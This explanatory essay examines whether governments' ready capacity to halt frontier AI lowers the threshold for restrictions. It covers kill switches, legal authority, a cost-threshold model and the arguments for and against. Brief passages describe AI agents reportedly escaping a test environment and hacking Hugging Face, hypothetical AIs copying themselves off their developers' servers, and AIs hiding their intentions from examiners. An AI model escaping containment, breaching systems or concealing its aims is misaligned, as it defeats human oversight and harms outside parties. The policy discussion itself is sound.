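# Whether ready enforcement capacity lowers the threshold for restricting AI

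## What ready enforcement capacity is and how its cost affects the decision to use it

Ready enforcement capacity is the technical means, legal authority and trained staff that a government builds in advance and leaves unused until it needs to halt or restrict artificial intelligence (AI). A halt is an order or agreement that stops the training, release or running of an AI model, temporarily or indefinitely. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies train on many thousands of specialised chips. In public, people usually call the idea a "kill switch". Heavy industry already has such switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the safety systems that stop a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous.

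Governments disagree about whether to have ready enforcement capacity for AI. The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in the US Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

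Supporters of ready enforcement powers worry that without them a government will act too late or not at all. Critics worry that if a halt is quick and easy to start, officials will start one too early, or use it to punish a political opponent or protect a favoured firm. Both worries are about how the difficulty of starting a halt affects the level of danger at which an official acts.

### What a government would build

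Most plans for a halt begin with hardware, because frontier training needs a large number of advanced chips and few factories make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology for each one is, from "low" (no working prototype exists) to "high" (no technological hurdle remains). The simplest measures score best. With existing technology, officials could find out from manufacturers where they shipped their chips, inspect data centres (the buildings full of computers where companies train and run models) and restrict what happens inside them. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use score low.

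Other researchers are more hopeful about the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation, so that whoever grants it could also cut off the computing power. Versions of this technology exist, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The think tank accepts that the chips would need hardening against people determined to get round them.

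*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting the electricity a weak backstop at best. Officials may not know which building the AI is running in, and data centres can keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Access to the model itself is easier to control, at least for some models. Most people use frontier models over the internet, on servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can cut off access within hours. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) and run it. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examined therefore depend on limiting open release and guarding weights against theft. They think shutting down a dangerous system is fairly straightforward while it stays inside data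 centres, but they are not sure anyone could do so once it has spread across personal computers.

Restricting AI also takes more than the ability to stop the machines. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) separate setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They compare this to income tax, where a tax code defines what is taxable, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors check afterwards. Their trigger would be a ceiling on the computation used in a training run. They prefer this to a test for dangerous abilities because a regulator can measure computation before the model exists, and a test can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computation that a given ability requires, so an expert panel would have to keep revising the ceiling.

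Ready enforcement capacity requires skilled staff, who take longer to assemble than most of the hardware measures. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible but lawful powers takes years. A government that starts when the danger is already plain will probably act too late or clumsily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same point to a proposed pre-release check on models, which would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's testing body for AI, had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

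### Means, authority and decision

Having the means to halt a model, having the authority to order the halt and deciding to order it are different things. A government may build the means and never use them, as Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* of the "Off Switch" they want the world to build. It may also decide to act but be unable to. Colgan and colleagues imagine the US government concluding tomorrow that an AI has escaped its operator's control and that someone must cut its power. They find that neither federal nor state officials could do that quickly and lawfully. They criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should make the decision and neglecting how anyone would carry it out.

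On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had plausible authority for the order but lacked the right means to carry it out. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Crude means of enforcement therefore don't necessarily prevent a halt, and they can make it broader than officials asked for.

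Legislators have started to separate the capacity to shut down AI from the decision to use it. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for instance, deals separately with the shutdown capability a company must maintain, the power to order its use and the finding required before such an order. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still finds it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

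It also matters which powers take effect first. Under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three proposals in Congress, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a model stopped without much of the system needed to judge whether it should be.

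### What it takes to start a halt

Activation cost is the time, technical work, legal steps and political capital an official needs to start a halt. The cost of halting is the harm the halt does once it is under way, such as lost services and delayed research. The two need separate treatment because preparation affects them differently.

Preparation helps most with the technical part of enforcement. If officials already know where the chips are and have rehearsed a shutdown with the companies, an order takes hours to carry out, but it could take months if they first have to find the chips. Good tools can also make a halt less disruptive. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users in June, its American customers could have kept access to the models.

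The legal part is more complicated. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought that older US statutes on defence production, exports and economic emergencies might provide some of the authority needed, but that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), no US agency has the authority to license models, so Congress would have to grant it. The paper recommends that Congress also exempt licensing from White House review and from notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments before the rule becomes binding. Those exemptions would directly reduce the legal part of activation cost.

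The Commerce Department avoided the delay in June without any new law. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. So officials willing to rely on uncertain legal authority could already start that halt with little legal difficulty. Some of the difficulty came afterwards. Whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model on American servers is unsettled, as an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, explains, and on 23 June one of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

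Contrary to the usual picture, legal preparation can make a halt harder to order as well as easier, depending on what the law says. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with real standards and a defined process. Such a law would give officials firmer authority than they had in June, but it could easily require more of them before they acted.

Political backlash is harder to reduce through preparation. An official who halts a popular model must answer to the model's users and investors, and to colleagues who fear that a foreign rival will catch up. Earlier legislative debate about the power gives the official some cover, but it can't make the halt popular. In June, even after the order had been obeyed, the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a frontier model might weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

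The economic part of the cost is the expense and disruption that come before a halt can begin, such as paying inspectors, perhaps compensating customers, and moving a hospital that relies on the model to a backup. Preparation lowers this cost where a backup already exists. Growing dependence on AI raises it, so it could be higher after years of government preparation than it was at the start.

Making restriction the default can bring the cost of activating it close to zero. OpenAI has such a system for its own AI agents, according to Axios. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. That seems reasonable for a company briefly pausing its own software, but a government that applied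 the same rule to a national halt would depend very heavily on the accuracy of its alarms.

### Mistaken halts and missed halts

A mistaken halt is one that an official orders when the danger does not justify it, whatever the motive. A missed halt is one that the danger did justify but that came too late or not at all. In an invented example of a missed halt, a testing agency finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The ministry's lawyers spend four months working out which statute applies. By the time they agree, the developer has published the weights, so switching off its servers would not stop people from using the model.

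Mistaken halts differ in their motives. A premature halt is a good-faith error based on weak or early evidence. For example, a minister might hear that a model has tried to copy itself to an outside server and shut it down for six weeks, only for engineers to discover that the log recorded a routine backup. A politically motivated halt punishes, rewards or pressures a company for reasons other than danger. A government could suspend a company's model a week after the company's head pays for opposition advertisements, citing a security flaw that three other models share but leaving those models online. A protectionist halt shields domestic or favoured firms from competition. A country might suspend a foreign model pending a safety review with no end date, while a local firm whose model got the same test results signs up the foreign model's customers.

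A premature halt and a politically motivated one can look alike from outside, and the June order could have begun with the same letter in either case. After the order, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the model's safeguards had a serious hole that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein observed that on Anthropic's account the order was an overreaction at best and part of a vendetta at worst.

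It is also easy to miscount mistaken halts. A halt is mistaken only if the danger, as a careful person would have estimated it that day, did not justify stopping the model. If a disaster would be bad enough, a 5% chance of it may justify a halt, even though about 19 out of 20 models that officials stop at that level of risk will turn out to have been harmless.

### A simple model of the threshold

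The threshold is the lowest probability of serious danger at which the person in charge would order a halt. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how activation cost changes this threshold.

Let p be the probability of danger, L the loss that a halt would avert, C the cost of halting, K the activation cost and b the official's private gain from the halt, such as a humbled opponent or a grateful donor. Everything except p is in the same units. The official halts when

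pL + b > C + K

The left side is what the official expects to gain by halting and the right side is what it costs. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (C + K − b) / L

Now let L = 1,000 and C = 50. If starting a halt costs nothing (K = 0), an honest official, for whom b = 0, acts once the probability of danger passes 5%. That is also the right threshold for society, since 5% of 1,000 is 50, the cost of the halt. If K = 100, perhaps because nobody knows where the chips are and the lawyers disagree, the same official waits until the probability passes 15%, so there is no halt when it is between 5% and 15%.

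For a self-interested official with b = 60, the threshold falls to minus 1% when K = 0. This official would halt even a model known to be safe, because the private gain alone exceeds the cost of halting. An activation cost of 60 cancels the private gain and brings the threshold back to 5%, but it also raises the honest official's threshold to 11%.

| Activation cost (K) | Threshold of the honest official (b = 0) | Threshold of the self-interested official (b = 60) |
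|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Below zero: halts any model |
| 60 | 11% | 5% |
| 100 | 15% | 9% |

No single activation cost K suits both the honest and the self-interested official. Raising K raises both thresholds equally, so the gap between them stays at b/L, or six percentage points. The system's designer therefore has to guess which kind of official will use it. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of disaster. Halting it would avert an expected loss of 80 at a cost of 50, but with K = 60 the honest official leaves it running, and society is worse off by 30. If the chance is 2%, halting averts an expected loss of only 20 at the same cost, but with K = 0 the self-interested official halts the model anyway, and society is again worse off by 30. Which mistake to guard against depends on how often each situation occurs, which the formula doesn't include.

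The calculation treats K purely as a hurdle, but some of it is real expense. If the 60 pays engineers to find the chips, an honest official who waits for 11% is doing the best they can with what is available, and whoever failed to prepare is at fault. If the 60 is paperwork meant only to slow people down, the only benefit of waiting is protection from the other official.

Private gain can also be negative. An official who owes their job to the AI industry might lose 40 by halting. This official's threshold is 9% even when the activation cost K is 0, so lowering K can't bring it down to 5%.

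One solution is to make bad halts harder than good ones, for example by requiring officials to show evidence of danger. Several proposals try to keep the ability to stop AI while limiting who can use it, including the "soft pause" proposed by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Another solution is to improve the evidence. Testing staff don't change the threshold, but they make the official's estimate of p more accurate, so an honest official makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. They don't restrain a self-interested official with K = 0, who halts regardless of the test results. This is a reason to use the phrase "ready capacity" carefully, since it covers both the means to stop AI and the people who can tell when to use them.

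The model doesn't account for the possibility that officials bear only part of C or L. C, the cost of halting, falls mostly on companies and their users, and an honest official who counts only a fifth of it will act when p reaches 1% instead of 5%. A minister who expects to leave office before any disaster, and so counts only half of L, will wait until p reaches 10%. The model also treats p as a known number, but in practice people dispute it, as the government and Anthropic did in June. An official who wants a halt for private reasons will probably find the alarming estimate more convincing, so b can affect the decision by raising the official's estimate of p.

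A halt may also fail because the weights are already public, developers abroad carry on, or the order comes after the system has spread. If a halt works only with probability q, the official can expect to avert qL, and the threshold becomes (C + K − b)/(qL). An unprepared government might face K = 100 and a halt that works half the time, so its honest official waits until the danger reaches 30%. If preparation removes the activation cost and raises the chance of success to 90%, that official acts at about 5.6%. The self-interested official, whose threshold was 18% without preparation, would now halt any system, however small the danger.

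## The case that ready capacity invites bad halts

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI, and the first objection they raise to their own plan is that regulators who have hammers may "hallucinate nails". An agency that can take dramatic action becomes more likely to take it, perhaps too early or unwisely. They call this a legitimate concern and admit they can't rule out abuse of the new powers.

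The full objection needs four premises. First, officials use a power more when it is easier to use. Second, the public blames them more for disasters than for benefits that never arrive. Third, rival companies and politicians will try to influence how the power is used for their own ends. Fourth, halts are hard to end.

Only the premise about how easy halts are to impose is directly about readiness. Fear of blame and the difficulty of ending a halt would affect any halt, including one that an unprepared government improvised. Steering depends partly on readiness, because people can misuse old powers as well as new ones, but a power that works reliably is more worth capturing. The general premises still count against preparation if making halts easier makes them more common, because the problems with halts would then occur more often.

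### Cheaper halts

The simple threshold model supports this premise, because a lower activation cost always lowers the probability of danger at which an official acts.

The premise is stronger than it appears in the model because officials also choose between a halt and other responses. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that US policymaking has accumulated so many veto points and procedures that measures the president can take alone have become tempting. These measures also feel fair because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

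Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Repairing the software would take money from Congress, cooperation between several agencies and work at thousands of hospitals, while halting the model would take one signature. An honest official might choose the halt even if the repairs would protect hospitals better and for longer, because the halt was the only option the government had prepared to carry out quickly. So a government that makes halting easier without speeding up other responses can distort the choice, even if everyone acts in good faith.

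The best reply is that the danger will justify some of the extra halts, which would previously have been too difficult to impose. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government may regulate more harshly once the public demands action, and that better information makes a heavy-handed emergency response less necessary. On this view, preparation could increase the number of halts and still make each one smaller. The June order against Anthropic, which ended up broader than officials had asked for, fits that argument. We need evidence from other government powers, beyond the arithmetic, to judge how much more often governments use a power when it becomes easier to use.

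Winter and Bullock also point out that most of their recommendations can't be used to halt AI development. These include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing, better hiring and stronger security at the laboratories. This answers the objection to their own plan fairly well, but it is a much weaker defense of ready enforcement capacity, whose whole purpose is to make a halt possible.

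Gathering information may not stay separate from enforcing rules either. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) examines proposals to license private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, which appeal to people who dislike direct regulation. The verifiers would need access to companies' systems, authority to compel disclosure and the power to suspend certificates. Stout concludes that this would rearrange state enforcement without replacing it.

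He would rather policymakers target particular dangerous capabilities and who can access them, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on customers. That would also limit the damage from overuse, because an official who can block only one capability has less power to misuse than one who can switch off the whole model.

### Fear of blame

After a disaster, the victims are known and an inquiry names the officials who let it happen. When a halt delays a medical discovery by two years, people are harmed too, but nobody can identify them. Mistaken halts are also hard to detect, because once a model is off, people may never learn that it was harmless, whereas a failure to halt is discovered when the harm occurs. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore counts all the harm from a disaster but only part of the harm from a halt, and experience rarely corrects the error.

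Several older regulators seem to fit the pattern. Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of an online debate about pausing AI, argues that regulation fails predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones. American medicines are mostly safe, but approval costs so much that few new ones appear, and he thinks hundreds of thousands of people die from the delays. San Francisco's housing regulators approve almost no housing.

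Alexander exaggerates his nuclear example when he says that the US has had no major accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, and no new plants until 2023. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and utilities finished dozens of reactors after 1975. But Winter and Bullock, who favour preparation, also think that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

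Matthew Barnett, a researcher but not the Barnett behind the technical plans for halting AI, goes further. In April 2024 he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that he could hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, so people who push for more AI regulation will probably overshoot. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, offered synthetic biology, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and AI itself as counterexamples. These examples are fair, and they suggest that the bias toward overregulation is common but not universal.

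Even a strong bias towards caution doesn't show that halts would do net harm. Alexander accepts that AI regulators would be overcautious but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Barnett's. He finds such overcaution depressing if the worst AI can do is produce more spam, but thinks anyone who fears that AI could destroy the world should perhaps accept regulators who obstruct AI as much as San Francisco obstructs housing.

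These precedents also concern permission to start something. A patient who never receives an unapproved drug usually doesn't know what they missed, but users and investors would notice within minutes if a popular AI model were halted. Fear of blame should therefore push officials much more towards halting models that are still in training than towards halting one that millions of people use at work.

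Officials can also fear blame for letting their country fall behind. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump warned in September 2026 that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. An American official who halts a domestic model after such a warning risks being seen as helping a rival power. Fear of that blame makes missed halts more likely.

A minister who has no means of stopping a model can say after a disaster that nobody could have stopped it. Building enforcement capacity removes that excuse, so it exposes officials to more blame for inaction as well as making it easier to act. The added pressure to act is useful if officials would otherwise wait too long, but harmful if they are already too quick to restrict AI.

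### Steering and elected oversight

An order that can take a company's product off the market within hours is valuable to its competitors. ABC News reported that the technology industry divided over a coordinated slowdown when prominent developers called for one in September 2026. A halt that freezes development of the most advanced models could protect the leader's position or give a company six months behind time to catch up, so even sincere companies have commercial reasons to want different terms.

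Winter and Bullock propose that elected officials oversee regulators to guard against overzealousness. In the US, this would fall to Congress and the White House. In the European Union, it would mean parliamentary oversight of the European AI Office and similar bodies. This remedy fits cases where an agency's staff overestimate the danger or grow too fond of their powers, because elected politicians can question the agency's head in public, cut its budget or change the law, and they hear from voters who want their AI services back.

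The remedy largely fails when the elected officials are the ones misusing the power. A president who wants to punish a company can use White House oversight to pass that instruction to the agency. Congress could pass a law to end the halt, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The company could lose most of its customers in the meantime. Members of Congress also have companies in their own states to protect.

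US agencies have also become less able to resist a president. After Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the plan in July, a reader pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June. According to the reader, the president can now dismiss at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the country's technology regulation. The ruling strengthens the kind of elected oversight that Winter and Bullock recommend, but it also removes a body of officials who could have refused an improper order.

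In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes the related complaint that policymakers moved quickly to set rules for frontier AI companies, while few clear limits apply to the government's own power to sanction them. Londono thinks this endangers constitutionally protected expression.

Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously when they discuss a separate objection, that governments might entrench themselves or punish their enemies. For this reason, they don't recommend wider emergency powers under laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They think the US government appeared to abuse powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries in its contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026. But they recognise that the executive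 might need to take the same actions quickly and without friction in a real emergency.

The paper offers no full solution. Its most specific suggestion is to forbid officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. That might stop a government from using AI against its citizens, but it wouldn't stop an official from signing an order to halt a private company's model. The paper's main protection against politically motivated halts is therefore to leave the most dangerous powers out of the plan. This is prudent, but it weakens the plan against the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, which the paper accepts call above all for quick and decisive executive action.

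In July Bullock answered the hammer objection differently, arguing that capable regulators would be good for AI companies too. If public demand for regulation surges, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way. This seems right for the industry as a whole, but it offers little to a single company that a president dislikes.

A stronger reply to the premise about steering is that politicians don't have to wait for new powers, as the June order showed. The realistic choice may therefore be between a prepared power with written conditions and an improvised one with hardly any. But this reply holds only if the new law restricts the old powers. If Congress adds a carefully limited power to halt AI and leaves the vague authorities in place, an official with bad motives can use them instead.

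### From modest controls to strict ones

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection covers much more than halts. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unusual dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, and they begin by defining the term. An extraordinary intervention has three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and that has not yet happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
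- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral authority.

An intervention can be extraordinary without all three marks, but each additional one raises the standard of justification it has to meet. A halt has all three if an official orders it alone, before any harm has occurred, because customers might misuse the model. Building the capacity through an ordinary act of Congress need not bypass normal government, and a statute that sets conditions for a halt can keep the later decision within it too. Kapoor and Narayanan's test therefore gives some support to preparing in advance, since a government that has no legislation when a crisis comes is more likely to act by decree.

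The mark about responsibility fits misuse better than loss of control. If a model escapes from its developer's servers and causes damage, the developer is much closer to being responsible than a company is when its customer breaks the law. Halting that developer's work is therefore less extraordinary by this standard, although it may still be precautionary.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that modest controls will lead to strict ones because capabilities leak. They regard testing before release and export controls on chips as fairly modest. But rivals, especially other countries, can match frontier capabilities within months, and open-weight models spread those capabilities to everyone. Each modest measure delays this spread only briefly, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce will need licences for releases, restrictions on open weights and perhaps limits on access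 to capable models over the internet. Eventually it would be deciding which research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

This argument is better than a simple warning about slippery slopes because it explains what would push the government from one step to the next. It applies mainly to attempts to keep a capability scarce for years. A six-week halt to let hospitals repair a flaw can still succeed if a rival catches up in six months, because it is only meant to gain a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

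Kapoor and Narayanan use historical examples to warn against reaching for extraordinary powers by default, but those examples also show that a democracy can retreat from such powers. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed required the offender to have knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption restrictions.

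Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience against cyberattacks means paying people to report software flaws and using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Resilience against biological weapons means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses, whereas one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat a policy of keeping models scarce. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

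Resilience would make halts necessary less often, but it can't always replace the power to halt. It takes years to build, works best against harms that people can anticipate, and requires patient cooperation between agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government does badly. A country could pursue both, but supporters of ready capacity face the risk that being able to halt AI might make building resilience seem less urgent.

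### Whether a halt would end

In the 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause on AI could become indefinite. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. By an indefinite pause he meant that society imposes legal restrictions with no fixed end date, and that these delay the spread of advanced AI, meaning systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, by more than ten years. The estimate isn't conditional on a pause having already begun. It covers bans that are open-ended from the start and rules so strict that they amount to a ban, as well as temporary pauses that governments keep extending. Barnett gave no figure for the chance that a particular short halt would turn into a long one, though he expected governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default.

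He sorted past moratoriums into those that ended and those that led to lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. A 2014 US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended, as did a partial one on genetic screening from 2013. The second group included the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. It also included Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government meant to last three months but which became part of a complete phase-out.

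The cases are illustrations, and nobody could calculate a rate from them. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing also fits badly, because it collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the 1963 test ban treaty revived the restriction.

Barnett argued that a pause on AI could be hard to end. If AI companies had to prove a system safe first, they might never manage it, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance very suddenly afterwards, which would give governments another reason to wait. People who want a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could take over the campaign. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper, and Barnett thought a pause of several decades might require something like a global police state.

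Alexander thought the police state unlikely because international agreements usually fail by going unsigned or by not working, and because people would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. Commercial pressure also makes a long halt less likely. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that the more valuable AI becomes, the harder companies will lobby to continue developing it. The US government's wish for a quick settlement in June 2026 is a small example of that pressure.

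David Manheim, who had argued in the debate for a pause, conceded Barnett's point that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he still doubted that governments would indefinitely keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant. Alexander also conceded a little, observing that California has nearly banned new housing without a police state by making it so difficult to build. Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, while an AI ban fails if someone can train the model in Switzerland.

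A halt would be hard to end with or without preparation, but preparation could make ending it easier or harder. Testing staff could tell a government when a problem is fixed, which would help with the lack of proof that worried Barnett. A law could also make a halt expire unless officials publicly renew it. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and a permanent halting agency would have the staff to maintain a restriction long after an improvised effort had collapsed.

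Barnett has since changed his position. In 2023 he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm and was open to licences for powerful AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that bans on technologies with large, quick advantages only delay them. They reinterpret two of his earlier examples, arguing that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, and that cloning has yet to offer anyone a competitive advantage. This weakens the comparison with AI that his 2023 argument relied on, although a delay of more than ten years would still count as an indefinite pause by his old definition.

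The three men work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fortune reported that Barnett moved there from AI research, but he had already made his doubts about regulation clear in posts from 2024.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) now favours speeding AI up, mainly because he expects this to save lives through faster medical progress. He doesn't revise the 10% to 50% estimate there. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He thinks a real pause would reduce the risk very little, so he opposes even a short one.

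## The case that halts should be quick and cheap to start

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, think that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. They want a worldwide halt, but they accept that too few people share their view for governments to order one now. They therefore mainly ask governments to build the means to halt AI development in advance, so that a later decision to stop doesn't fail for lack of preparation.

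### The Off Switch

Barnett and Scher call these means an Off Switch. Its technical part would let officials find dangerous AI projects, shut them down quickly and check that nobody was running others elsewhere. Its legal and institutional parts would settle who may order a halt (Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states) and who carries it out. The switch would have several levels, so officials could stop only some activities or stop them for a shorter time. A first version might cover only the United States.

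A full halt could have three stages. Officials would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's servers. The second stage would be a pause of months or years, which the US might begin alone if it were far enough ahead of China. The pause would give time to set up the third stage, a moratorium lasting years or decades, until researchers had good reason to think further progress was safe. Reducing the time and effort needed to begin would help to start such a halt, but it would do little to keep one going for twenty years.

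Barnett and Scher think people who doubt the extinction risk should support the switch too, because governments could use the same monitoring and enforcement to fight terrorists and slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is a good reason to build the monitoring, but a weaker reason to build the power to stop all frontier development for decades, which a government looking for terrorists would hardly ever need. Doubters may also notice that governments do use the switch in Barnett and Scher's preferred future.

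They concede that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and they hope that careful design and joint enforcement by many countries would reduce that danger. They also say false alarms could be costly. They leave the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers to further research, although most of the dispute about activation cost depends on it.

Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that an off-switch is the ability to impose fairly strict restrictions on the most powerful general AI systems if the political will to do so appears (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said it needn't shut down all AI development, and he thought the political will was missing.

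### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the request, and his office reported that the number of signers had passed 1,300 by 4 August (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

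OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but only a small minority of staff signed it. According to a count that AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the signers were about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The signers weren't yet asking anyone to slow down, so people with very different views could join. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao thought that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

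A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop itself for a while, but if it stays stopped while its rivals continue, it loses its place in the market. That loss is a large part of the company's activation cost.

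In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this model can make cooperation on AI look harder than it is. He imagines two rival countries. For either one, the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because coming first lowers the risk and gives it more say over what follows. But if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which probably outweighs the benefit of winning.

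In this example, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so tools for checking compliance could help even before a halt by giving each side a reason to expect the other to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that they wouldn't help with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, since it would rush anyway.

### Why supporters want speed

AI can change a great deal in a few months, while governments often take years to prepare, so a halt that is slow to start may come too late. Winter and Bullock give an example of how quickly laws can go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models.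 Changing the bill's $100 million threshold would have taken another bill.

A high activation cost raises the threshold for ordering a halt, but an official can still order one once the evidence is strong enough. Delay lowers the chance that the halt will work, and no amount of evidence helps if the developer has already published the model's weights. The argument from speed therefore doesn't require every part of the activation cost to be low. If officials had to spend an afternoon writing down their evidence, few halts would come too late because of it.

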